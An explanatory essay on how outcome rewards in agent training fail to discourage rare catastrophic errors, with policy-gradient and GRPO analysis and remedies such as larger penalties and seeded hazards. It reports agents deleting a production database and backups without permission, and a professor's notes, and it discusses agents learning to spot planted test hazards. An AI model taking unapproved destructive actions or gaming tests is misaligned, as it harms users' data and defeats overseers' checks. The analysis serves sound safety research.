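# Process Rewards and Outcome Rewards for Rare Catastrophic Errors by AI Agents

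## How agents are trained on rewards, and what counts as a rare catastrophic error

An outcome reward scores an AI system during training only on the result of an attempt, such as whether a program passes its tests. A process reward scores how the system worked, including the steps it took, their order and its precautions. Researchers first compared the two mainly on mathematics problems, where the aim was to get more answers right. The choice now also affects safety, because language models operate computers on people's behalf. An agent can complete thousands of tasks correctly with a habit that will one day cause it to wipe a database. Outcome rewards do little to remove the habit, because the disaster almost never happens during training. One proposed remedy is to grade careful habits (checking a target, making a backup, asking before deleting) on every attempt, whether or not anything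 goes wrong. This idea is plausible but still a hypothesis, and outcome rewards have advantages too. They often take little work to compute, and at their best they measure what the user wanted.

### How an agent acts and learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produces a sentence, a program or a command. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a database connection. The surrounding software gives the model an instruction and a list of the available tools. The model writes a call to a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next call from the updated text. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit. A command that clears a scratch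 folder and a command that erases a company's records may differ by one word in a path, and the software will run either one unless someone has built in a barrier.

One complete attempt, from the instruction to the final state of the system, is an episode. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model run many episodes, score each one, and then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities. Most methods in use for language models belong to the policy gradient family, "policy" being the field's word for an agent's rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form, the update after one episode is

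Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The action at step t is aₜ, the model's input text at that step is hₜ, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the action. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the episode's score, b is a baseline (roughly, the expected score), and α is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes every action in the episode a little more likely if R is above b, and a little less likely if R is below b.

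A single number, R − b, multiplies the whole sum, so a reckless step that happened to do no harm gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. Over many episodes, these pushes tend to cancel for actions that don't affect the score, because such actions occur in good and bad episodes alike. Actions that do affect the score get a net push. The method learns what works in this way, but only from episodes that took place.

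Some methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Group-relative training instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Suppose that each attempt scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and that six of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.75, so each passing attempt gets +0.25 and each failing one gets −0.75. (A common version also divides these figures by the spread of scores in the group.) If all eight attempts pass, every difference is zero and the scores don't push the model in any direction, even if four attempts were careful and four were not.

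### What the score measures, and who assigns it

Research on reasoning tasks distinguishes outcome rewards from process rewards by how much of a response each score covers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a single score to a complete response, and a process reward model as one that scores each step, taking into account the problem and the steps before it. For agents, a slightly different distinction is more useful, based on whether the score depends only on the result or also on the agent's conduct. For example, a grader might read the full record of an agent's commands and return one score for how carefully it worked. This is a process reward even though it is a single score for the whole episode, because two episodes with identical results can get different scores if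 the agent's conduct differed.

Rewards also differ in the kind of grader that produces them. The simplest grader is a programmed check, a piece of code that tests for something definite. Unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones, are the standard example. Liu and colleagues say that such checks give clear verdicts without costly and noisy human judgement, but that someone must be able to write the specification and many checks give feedback only at the end. Programmed checks usually grade outcomes, but they can also grade the process. For example, a short script can search the record of an agent's actions for a backup command that comes before a delete command.

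Developers train a process reward model, which is a network that scores individual steps, on many labelled examples of steps. The labels may come from human experts or an automated procedure. A step has no obvious definition. Some systems in the survey score single tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while others merge neighbouring steps into larger ones.

The labels can also mean different things. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that record a step's expected contribution to the final answer from labels that record whether the step itself is correct. The two often agree in mathematics, but they differ when an agent deletes a folder without checking where the path leads. The task nearly always succeeds with or without the check, so if the label estimates the chance of success, the unchecked delete scores almost as well as the checked one. Only a label that treats the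 missing check as a fault will clearly distinguish them. Rewards given at every step can therefore provide little more information than a reward for the outcome.

The remaining kind of grader is a model judge, a language model that grades the agent's record against written criteria, often with a critique. It is similar to what the survey calls a generative reward model, which writes an assessment and derives a score from it. A judge can apply criteria that are hard to program, such as whether a question to the user was worth asking. However, it is slower and more expensive to run than a model that only outputs a number, and it can be wrong. Developers can have a judge grade results as well as conduct, so whether a reward is a process reward depends on what is graded, not on the kind of grader.

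### Three marks of a rare catastrophic error

A rare catastrophic error by an agent happens infrequently, causes a large or irreversible loss, and involves no intent to harm.

Whether an error is rare depends on the number of training episodes, with no sharp cutoff. Ordinary training will probably correct a mistake that spoils one episode in ten, because it shows up constantly, but a mistake that occurs once in a million episodes may never show up. An error need not threaten humanity to be catastrophic; it only has to be disastrous for whoever suffers the loss, such as a firm that loses its customer records or a scholar who loses their notes. The condition about intent excludes sabotage, hidden aims, and agents that an attacker has hijacked. These are serious problems, but careful habits are a poor defense against them, because an agent that intends damage could also use checks to make sure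 it hits its target.

The best-known case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of a live system, and found an access token for the company's infrastructure while troubleshooting. It then tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which held live data. On Crane's account, as reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the cloud provider Railway on April 24 deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

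No human had approved the deletion. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage that followed lasted more than 30 hours. Rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records, and Crane reported that three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. A rule reportedly barred the agent from taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. That explanation may not describe what produced the command, because a model generates an explanation after the event the way it generates any other text. Most of the detail also comes from Crane, who was the injured party, but his account is clear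 that nobody requested a deletion and that the agent did not ask anyone before making it.

In the autumn case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his whole current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes were gone. Cross dates the deletion to November 4, 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported it two days later. The agent told Baude that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". He recovered them from earlier versions saved in Dropbox and published the story as a warning. The model version and the way it reached his files are not public, so it is unclear whether the agent misread the request, the file tools had a fault, or the permissions were wider than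 Baude intended.

Both victims recovered their data, so it is debatable whether either loss was irreversible. It seems best to judge the action by the damage it would have done without outside help. Baude's files survived because Dropbox kept copies that Claude could not delete. On an ordinary disk with no backup, the same deletion would have been permanent. In the PocketOS case, 30 hours without a booking system was a large loss even though the data was recovered.

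News stories like these show that such accidents happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody reports the uneventful episodes. They can also be wrong about the cause. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, examined the suspicion that AI had deleted a season of a Swedish reality show, which then had to be re-edited. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. Rates have to come from developers, who can count severe actions across a known number of episodes.

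### A rare situation or a rare slip

An agent finishes a software task, the tests pass, and it then deletes the temporary files and the test database it made along the way. Before it sends the delete command, it may or may not check which system the command will hit. The connection nearly always points to the test system, so the final state is the same whether or not the agent checks, with the work done and the temporary data gone. In rare cases the connection points to the live system, perhaps because someone changed a setting the week before. An agent that checks will notice and stop, but one that doesn't will delete the customers' data. The check is a careful habit, meaning a routine precaution that an observer can see in ordinary episodes, and the misdirected connection is a hazard, meaning a feature of the situation that makes carelessness disastrous.

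The chance of a disaster in any one episode is roughly the chance that a hazard is present multiplied by the chance that the agent acts carelessly when one is. This product can be tiny because the agent almost never meets a hazard, even if it is careless every day. It can also be tiny when the agent works beside a hazard all day, such as live data that one command could damage, but almost always checks before acting.

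An incident from September 2026 looks like a rare situation. A developer had set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook junctions, which are Windows pointers that look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, for real folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted those, damaging the project's version history beyond recovery. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The story rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and nobody has verified it independently. If it is accurate, the agent may have been clearing folders in its usual way, which does no harm unless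 a folder contains a junction. The developer's instruction to modify only the test copy did not help because the agent mistook the original for part of that copy.

The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The agent had access to a token that could delete live data, which was a feature of the situation. But the agent also guessed when it could have asked, and nobody knows how often the same model would make the same guess with the same access.

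This difference affects what a grader can detect during training. When the situation is rare but the carelessness is common, every ordinary episode gives a grader of conduct plenty to mark down, even though the results look perfect. When the slip itself is rare, the agent behaves well in ordinary episodes, and a grader of conduct has very little to correct. If the training environment reproduces the hazard faithfully, each slip that does occur will also damage the result, so an outcome reward will register it too. The case for grading careful habits is therefore strongest for agents like the one that tidies up without looking, which are routinely careless but rarely in a situation where carelessness does harm.

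## Why a score on final results barely discourages rare disasters

The agent in the earlier example deletes its temporary data after a software task and only sometimes checks which system the delete command will affect. A simple model shows how training with an outcome reward affects how often it checks.

### A model of one precaution

Let q be the probability that the agent checks its target before deleting. A check lowers the episode's score by a small amount c. With probability h, the episode contains a hazard, here a connection that points to live data. If there is a hazard and the agent does not check, a disaster follows with probability d, which is less than 1 because some careless deletions hit nothing that matters. A disaster lowers the score by L. For simplicity, assume that a check always reveals the hazard and that the agent can then correct the connection and finish the job.

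| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | probability that the agent checks | changes during training |
| c | score lost by checking | 0.01 |
| h | probability that a hazard is present | 0.001 |
| d | probability that an unchecked hazard causes a disaster | 0.2 |
| L | score lost in a disaster | 1 |

If the agent gets everything else right, its expected score is

V = 1 − qc − (1 − q)hdL

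and the effect of checking slightly more often is

dV/dq = hdL − c

The term hdL is the expected loss that a check prevents, and c is the amount the check subtracts from the score. Policy gradient training moves q in whichever direction raises the expected score, so the agent learns to check more often if hdL − c is positive and less often if it is negative. In the example, hdL is 0.001 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.0002, one-fiftieth of c. The difference is −0.0098, so training pushes the agent to skip the check.

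These values are illustrative. With the others held fixed, checking would break even if L were 50, if 5% of episodes contained a hazard, or if a check lowered the score by only 0.0002. If checks caught only some of the hazards, the benefit would shrink in proportion.

Developers do penalize extra steps. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company's coding model loses reward for effort, measured as a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an episode. For effort x the penalty is ((1 + kx)^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1 − r)), where the constants k and r set the shape of the curve. The penalty grows at a rate of (1 + kx)^(−r) per unit of effort, which is highest when x is small. Checking the target once more therefore loses the most reward on short, easy jobs, and tidying up is often a short, easy job. MiniMax's *Forge*, an account of the system that trained the Chinese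 developer's M2.5 model, also describes a reward for speed, based on relative completion time.

The figure of 0.01 is a guess, because how much a single check lowers the agent's reward depends on the scheme's settings. A check could have no effect on the reward if the scheme ignores effort, and could even raise it if checking also helps the agent finish the task.

### Disasters that training rarely samples

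If checks were free, the push towards checking would be +0.0002. That is the right direction, but disasters would still be hard to sample. An unchecked episode ends in disaster with probability hd, or once in 5,000 episodes. The chance of at least one disaster in n unchecked episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 15,000 episodes. In group-relative training, about one in 625 groups of eight unchecked attempts (0.16%) contains a disaster.

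Even that one group may not discourage skipping the check. If all eight attempts skip it and one ends in disaster, the average score is 0.875. Relative to that average, the disastrous attempt gets −0.875 and the other seven get +0.125 each, so the effects on skipping cancel out. The disaster discourages skipping only if some attempts in the group did check. If four attempts check and four skip, and one of those that skip ends in disaster, the four that checked get +0.5 in total and the four that skipped get −0.5.

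Late in training, when the agent has nearly mastered the task, every attempt in a group usually succeeds, so the group provides no training signal (Li and Shi, 2026, *RLVP*). Some training methods discard such groups.

Ordinary failures add noise. Suppose a quarter of episodes fail for unrelated reasons. Then 15,000 unchecked episodes contain about 3,750 ordinary failures and three disasters, all of which score 0. The gap of 0.0002 in average score would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 40 million episodes with the check and as many without it. Comparing attempts at the same task removes some of this noise, and training can make progress without a statistically significant result. But over shorter stretches, random variation from ordinary failures will affect training much more than disasters will.

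Testing before release has the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) argue in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the failures that decide whether a system is safe to release are often too rare to appear in any test set of practical size. In the example, a test of 1,000 unchecked episodes has an 82% chance of containing no disaster. Researchers can sometimes forecast the worst cases by extrapolating from the worst scores they observed. However, Schwarzer and Niekum show that these forecasts can be too low when a rare kind of failure is missing from the test set but present in deployment. This method is especially hard to apply to the database example if the scores record only results, because a careless deletion that happens to do no harm scores the same as a careful one, which leaves no nearly bad scores to extrapolate from.

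Models receive far more queries in deployment than in any test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur.

### A wiped database that scores like a failed test

The incentive problem would remain even if training could measure every average exactly. Suppose the user loses an hour of work to a failed task and 10,000 hours to a wiped database. On that scale, L should be 10,000, and the benefit of a check is 2, which is 200 times the effort it takes. But a score from 0 to 1 gives 0 to both the failed task and the wiped database, so L cannot exceed 1, however much data is collected. If the tests don't cover the live database, L may be zero. Developers can raise L with a larger penalty, or raise h by planting hazards in training tasks, but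 both changes bring complications.

The model so far also makes outcome rewards look better than they are, because it assumes that a careful agent can always finish the job. Often the right response to a hazard is to stop and ask. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that when only success earns reward, a safe fallback is always worse than a long-shot attempt, even if a wrong action could corrupt a database.

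Suppose an agent must hand the task back if it finds live data, and an unfinished task scores 0. In episodes with a hazard, the careful agent then always scores 0, while the careless one scores 1 in the 80% where nothing breaks. On average per episode, checking now loses 0.001 through abandoned tasks and gains 0.0002 through avoided disasters. The reward would discourage checking even if the check itself didn't lower the score.

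Group-relative training makes the imbalance worse when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four careful attempts that score 0.99 and four careless ones that score 1, all successful. Their differences from the average are −0.005 and +0.005. The standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing by it turns these differences into −1 and +1. By comparison, when six of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets only about +0.58 after the same division.

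In groups where half the attempts are careful, the push against checking is about 50 times the push from disasters when training uses plain differences, and more than 3,000 times when it divides them by the spread. Cursor does not divide by the spread because doing so greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

### How the signal fades as it works

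Now suppose that a developer has fixed the incentive, so that hdL − c is a positive number g. Training still removes the last of the carelessness very slowly. A network does not store q directly. In a simple logistic model, it computes a number θ for the decision and converts it into a probability with q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training adjusts θ. Because q changes with θ at the rate q(1 − q), the average push on θ is

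dV/dθ = q(1 − q)(hdL − c)

This is the two-action case of a general formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). In that formula, the push on each action's parameter is the action's probability times the difference you get by subtracting the average score from the action's score.

Write s = 1 − q for the rate at which the agent skips the check. When s is small, the push on θ is approximately gs, so it shrinks along with the carelessness that it is correcting. With step size α, the skipping rate changes at about −αgs² per episode, and the solution is

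1/s = 1/s₀ + αgt

where s₀ is the starting rate and t is the number of episodes. Reducing skipping from 10% to 1% raises 1/s from 10 to 100, a change of 90. The next tenfold cut, to 0.1%, needs a change of 900. If the first cut takes a million episodes, the second takes ten million and the third a hundred million. The reason is that an agent that skips one check in a thousand rarely produces the careless episodes that would teach it to stop. If the push on θ stayed constant instead, each tenfold cut would take about the same amount of training.

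Mei and colleagues prove that the method is inherently this slow. In their setting, every action in every situation has its own parameter, and training follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. The gap to the best possible score shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a better analysis could improve only the constants. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends both results to any constant step size, so taking larger steps doesn't change the 1/t rate. The paper also gives an adaptive step size that does change it.

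Adding a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, also speeds up convergence, as Mei and colleagues show, but the final policy keeps some randomness. With a bonus of weight τ, the final odds of checking are e^(g/τ) to 1. If g is 0.0002, getting the skipping rate down to 1% requires a very weak bonus, with τ at about 0.00004.

These theorems don't apply directly to a language model because it shares its parameters across all situations. Arora and colleagues prove a related result for language models. Under a mild technical condition, as one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the total probability of the others.

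In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) show this effect experimentally. They trained a small model, DistilGPT2, to complete the phrase "This man is a" without toxic language. They limited completions to two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard methods cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that deliberately searched for low-scoring outputs and made them less likely reduced it much further. The average reward was nearly the same for all the methods, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the difference.

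Zhao and colleagues note that training can also lower the probability of a bad output it never samples, by raising the probability of alternatives or by generalising from similar outputs. The best objections to the argument depend on these effects or on the size of modern training runs.

### Whether larger training runs are enough

Fifteen thousand episodes is not many by current standards. MiniMax reports that its system processes on the order of millions of samples a day. If a sample is roughly one episode, a run of ten million episodes takes days. An agent that never checked would cause about 2,000 disasters in such a run, which would provide many examples to learn from.

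A puzzle experiment supports this objection. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on games in which a familiar tool usually works. Sometimes the tool has stopped working for good, and the player should switch to another after a few failures. The researchers controlled how often the example games showed this switch, then trained the models further with outcome rewards.

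None of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in one in 232 of the relevant decisions or fewer. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that appeared in one decision in 232. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning when that number was about 35. Group size therefore matters too. For the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. This evidence suggests that when a run fails to learn a rare switch, the reason is often that the run was too short.

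The estimate of 2,000 disasters assumes that hazards are as common in training as in real work. Agents often train in disposable environments with no live data, where h is zero and no amount of training produces a disaster. The estimate also assumes that the agent never checks, and an agent that already checks 99% of the time would cause only about 20 disasters.

Larger runs don't improve the incentive. In the puzzle, switching at the right moment earned a higher score, so the models only needed to come across it often enough. In the database example, checking in all ten million episodes would lose 100,000 points and save 2,000, so a longer run would only make the agent more certain to skip the check.

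### Whether everyday mistakes teach general care

Checking also prevents ordinary failures. For example, an agent that confirms which folder it is in will avoid editing the wrong file, a common mistake that fails tests. Let m be the share of episodes in which the check prevents an ordinary failure that would have lost one point. The push towards checking becomes hdL + m − c. With the example's other values, it turns positive once m exceeds 0.0098. Outcome rewards therefore encourage a check that prevents one ordinary failure in a hundred episodes, and the check protects against disasters as a side effect. This seems to be the best argument for keeping outcome rewards unchanged.

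A score on final results encourages some precautions more than others. Reading a file before changing it helps with everyday work, but making a backup before a deletion or asking for permission almost never affects whether the tests pass, so m is close to zero for these two. Li and Shi chose rules that had no bearing on whether the task succeeded, such as verifying a precondition before acting, and tested them in simulated system administration and customer service. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

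Care could still spread from the first kind of precaution to the second. In the puzzle experiment, the models learned to switch tools for all nine test rules in 53 of 210 runs, for none in 138, and for some but not all in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training had reinforced a general skill of switching after the familiar tool fails.

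This is evidence that habits can generalise, but the nine rules had the same structure, and going from careful editing to careful deletion is a bigger step. Whether agents that make fewer small errors also make fewer large ones is a separate empirical question.

### Whether training erodes caution

Before training with rewards begins, an agent's network has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty of advice about backups, so the agent may check its targets from the start. If it does, outcome rewards don't have to teach caution, but they might weaken it.

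The fading signal helps here, because the factor q(1 − q) also slows changes in the wrong direction. An agent that skips only 0.1% of checks has few careless episodes for training to reward. When checking lowers the average reward, the skipping rate takes ten times as long to climb from 0.1% to 1% as from 1% to 10%. A short run might therefore leave a strong checking habit almost intact, while a longer run with the same reward could remove it.

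Many developers, including Cursor, also add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the model here, with a penalty of weight β, the best compromise between reward and drift multiplies the original odds of checking by e^((hdL − c)/β). If the agent starts out checking 95% of the time, it ends up checking about 88% of the time with β = 0.01, but only about 0.1% of the time with β = 0.001. So whether the penalty preserves the habit of checking depends on how large β is relative to c.

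The puzzle results suggest that outcome training puts half-established habits at risk. Before this training, the models divided their probability between the two tools. Afterwards, they chose the better-scoring tool more often. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, the probability of switching after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, because one failure was too little evidence to justify a switch. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. By analogy, an agent that checks about half the time would move towards skipping checks if they lowered its score overall.

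When the right action was rare at the start, training cut its remaining probability by a quarter to a half, even though that action would have raised the score. The models earned most of their rewards with the familiar tool, so training reinforced its use. An agent that checks only occasionally could lose the habit in the same way, even if the incentive favored checking. Developers can detect this by counting checks at successive stages of training.

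### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when training on average performance is enough for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then train on the decisions that actually come up. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up.

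His formal version considers a sequence of T decisions. The value of a decision is the expected utility if the system makes it and behaves well from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference in value between any two options at one step, and let k be the number of steps before training can respond to new data. The goal is to keep total utility at most a constant times ρk√T below an aligned system's, so that the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows.

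Suppose that a typical decision is worth one unit, k is 100, and the system makes a million decisions. If ρ is 1, the bound is 100,000 (ignoring the constant), or a tenth of the million units at stake. If one decision can destroy 10,000 units, so that ρ is 10,000, the bound is a billion, which is a thousand times the total at stake and therefore guarantees nothing. Christiano notes that mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple convex problems but not for neural networks, where he expects something similar on heuristic grounds.

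A wiped database does not clearly fall on either side of this line. For PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its production data, the stakes of one decision were very high. For the developer of a model that handles millions of sessions, one customer's loss is a small part of the total, and the developer might reasonably call the setting low-stakes. But retraining takes time, and *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's distinction, loosely suggests a delay of one to three months. If careless agents made 100,000 deletions a day under the example's assumptions, they would cause 20 disasters a day, or between 600 and 1,800 before the retrained model arrived, and each affected customer would bear their own loss in full.

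Christiano also assumes that the training objective measures the true value of each decision, so the argument addresses the sampling problem but treats the incentive problem as already solved. A later reviewer of the post wrote that existing techniques are good enough to declare victory on low-stakes alignment. That may be right about the techniques, but a developer who trains agents on a pass-or-fail score does not satisfy Christiano's assumption. Such a score counts a lost database as one failed test, which makes it the wrong objective even when only averages matter.

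Christiano described the other half of the problem as handling catastrophes, and said that he did not yet know how to formulate it. The Alignment Research Center, where he later worked on this question, tried to make part of it precise in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which addresses the worry that training for average performance can fail to control rare, very harmful events. If a catastrophe is improbable enough, even billions of samples may not contain one. The researchers therefore want to estimate its probability from the network's structure, without having to find an input that triggers it. They reported that their methods had not yet beaten simpler ones that sample more heavily where failures are likely. In *Competing with sampling*, the center says it hopes only to match the performance of sampling in the fully general case.

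Much of that work is about systems that might cause harm on purpose, which careful habits would not prevent, but one of its reasons for worrying about rare failures also applies to accidents. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that rare failures can become much more likely when a system moves to new circumstances. In the database example, an agent might learn to skip its check in an environment where one episode in a thousand contains a hazard, then work for a company where one in ten does. Its unchecked deletions would cause a disaster once in 50 episodes instead of once in 5,000.

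## Making rare disasters count in outcome-based training

A developer who keeps scoring outcomes can still try to give rare disasters more weight. In the database example, a check prevents an average loss of hdL = 0.0002 but lowers the score by c = 0.01. Training will favor the check only if the developer raises L (the score lost in a disaster), raises h (the share of episodes with a hazard), or stops training on the plain average score.

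### Larger penalties

Checking raises expected reward once L exceeds 50. If a wiped database scores −99 instead of 0, L is 100, the expected benefit of a check is 0.02, and the net gain is 0.01. Disasters are still as rare as before, so the effect comes from a few very large updates, but on average training pushes the agent towards checking.

Many training systems then cancel the larger penalty, because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard form of group-relative training, usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the eighth wipes the database and scores x. The average is (7 + x)/8, which puts the disaster 7(1 − x)/8 below it. The standard deviation is √7(1 − x)/8. Dividing the first by the second removes x:

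z = −7/√7 = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The disaster gets −2.65 whether it scores 0 or −50, and each success gets +0.38. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states the general rule that standardised scores stay the same when all scores in a group are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per group, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores.

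If the group also contains an ordinary failure, the size of the penalty does matter, but a large penalty can make training reinforce that failure. Suppose a group has six successes that score 1, one ordinary failure that scores 0, and one disaster. If the disaster also scores 0, both bad attempts get an advantage of −1.73. If it scores −50, the disaster gets −2.65 and the ordinary failure gets +0.33, almost as much as a success (+0.39).

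The larger penalty therefore does little to encourage checking. When L was 1, the push against checking was about 3,400 times the push from disasters in groups where half the attempts check and nothing else separates them. No penalty brings that ratio below about 3,300. If a quarter of attempts fail for ordinary reasons, most groups already have a wide spread, and the ratio falls to a few hundred.

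Other ways of rescaling keep some or all of the penalty. The table gives the disaster's final score in a group with seven successes. For the last row, the batch has 1,024 attempts, and a quarter of them fail in ordinary ways.

| Rescaling | Disaster scores 0 | Disaster scores −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's average | −0.875 | −44.6 |
| Subtract it, then divide by the group's spread | −2.65 | −2.65 |
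| Subtract it, then divide by the whole batch's spread | −2.0 | −27 |

A GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, as Cursor does. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) replaces it with a fixed multiplier and reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), though, the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together.

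In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) keep the division by the standard deviation but apply it separately to the task reward and to each kind of violation before adding them up with weights. The weight on a violation rises during training while its measured rate is above a target and falls while the rate is below it. If training combined the scores before dividing, changing one weight would change the shared denominator and so distort the effect of all the others. In a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, separate standardisation kept agents closer to the specified limits without hurting performance.

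This fix only partly helps in the database example. The task reward still includes the 0.01 for effort, and standardising still inflates that small difference, so the weight on disasters would have to be about 3,300 times the weight on the task. The measured disaster rate is also unreliable when disasters are rare. Girgis and colleagues set targets of 1% in their gridworld. In the database example, a batch of 1,024 unchecked deletions has only an 18% chance of containing even one disaster.

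### Credit for stopping

When the right response to a hazard is to hand the task back, the score for an unfinished task matters as much as the penalty for a disaster. A careless agent that meets a hazard averages 0.8, or 0.6 if a disaster scores −1, so handing the task back must score higher than that.

A large reward for stopping can teach an agent to stop every time. Arora and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent could look for the goal, worth 1, or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. With one standard method, the agent's use of the safe square fell towards zero when the reward for it was 0.1. At 0.2, the agent still had some success but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it always went to the safe square.

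Their remedy changes the objective. If f is the credit for stopping, and p_S and p_E are the probabilities of success and error, training maximises

(1 − f) log p_S + f log(1 − p_E)

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes unlikely, which keeps the agent from giving up on the task. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with rewarding success alone. The model learned from results when to stop, without anyone labelling the problems that were too hard for it.

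This is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach restraint where errors are common. But the logarithm adds almost nothing when errors are rare. Its slope with respect to p_E is −1/(1 − p_E), so at an error rate of 0.0002 the incentive to reduce errors is only 1.0002 times what it would be without the logarithm.

### Seeded hazards

Developers can also raise h by planting hazards in training tasks, for example by pointing one connection in ten at a copy of a live database and scoring the damage. With h at 0.1, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. This is twice the reward lost by checking, so training now favors checking even though the penalty is unchanged.

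Seeding at this rate has the same effect on the average score as raising L to 100, but it also supplies a hundred times as many examples. One in 50 unchecked episodes now ends in disaster, so about 150 of them give a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, where 15,000 were needed before. In group-relative training, all eight attempts at a seeded task face the same hazard. If none of them checks, the group has an 83% chance of containing at least one disaster.

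Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group can also undo the benefit of seeding. Suppose half the attempts in each group check, and rewards differ only because of the penalty for checking and any disaster. In the nine out of ten groups with no hazard, the division turns the tiny penalty for checking into a full-sized push against it. Even among groups with a hazard, 41% have no disaster, and their push against checking outweighs the push for it from the other hazard groups. Without this division, seeding works as intended.

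The gridworld that Girgis and colleagues used is a simple case of seeding. A fifth of its tiles were lava, so the agent had to deal with danger in every episode. OpenAI has done something similar with coding agents by adding a simulated user who makes conflicting edits.

Building convincing hazards is harder in realistic software environments than in a gridworld. If planted databases all have similar names or contain obviously invented customers, an agent can get the most reward by checking only when it sees those signs. It would then pass every test with planted hazards and still skip the check at a real company. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the hazards and testing on kinds they left out of training. They also have to choose how often hazards appear. If every deletion task contains one and the right response is to ask the user, the agent will learn to ask every time.

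### Importance sampling

Seeding makes hazards seem more common to the agent than they are. Importance sampling, a statistical method, corrects for this by giving the oversampled events less weight. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) applies it to simulators in which the experimenter can set the rate of rare events.

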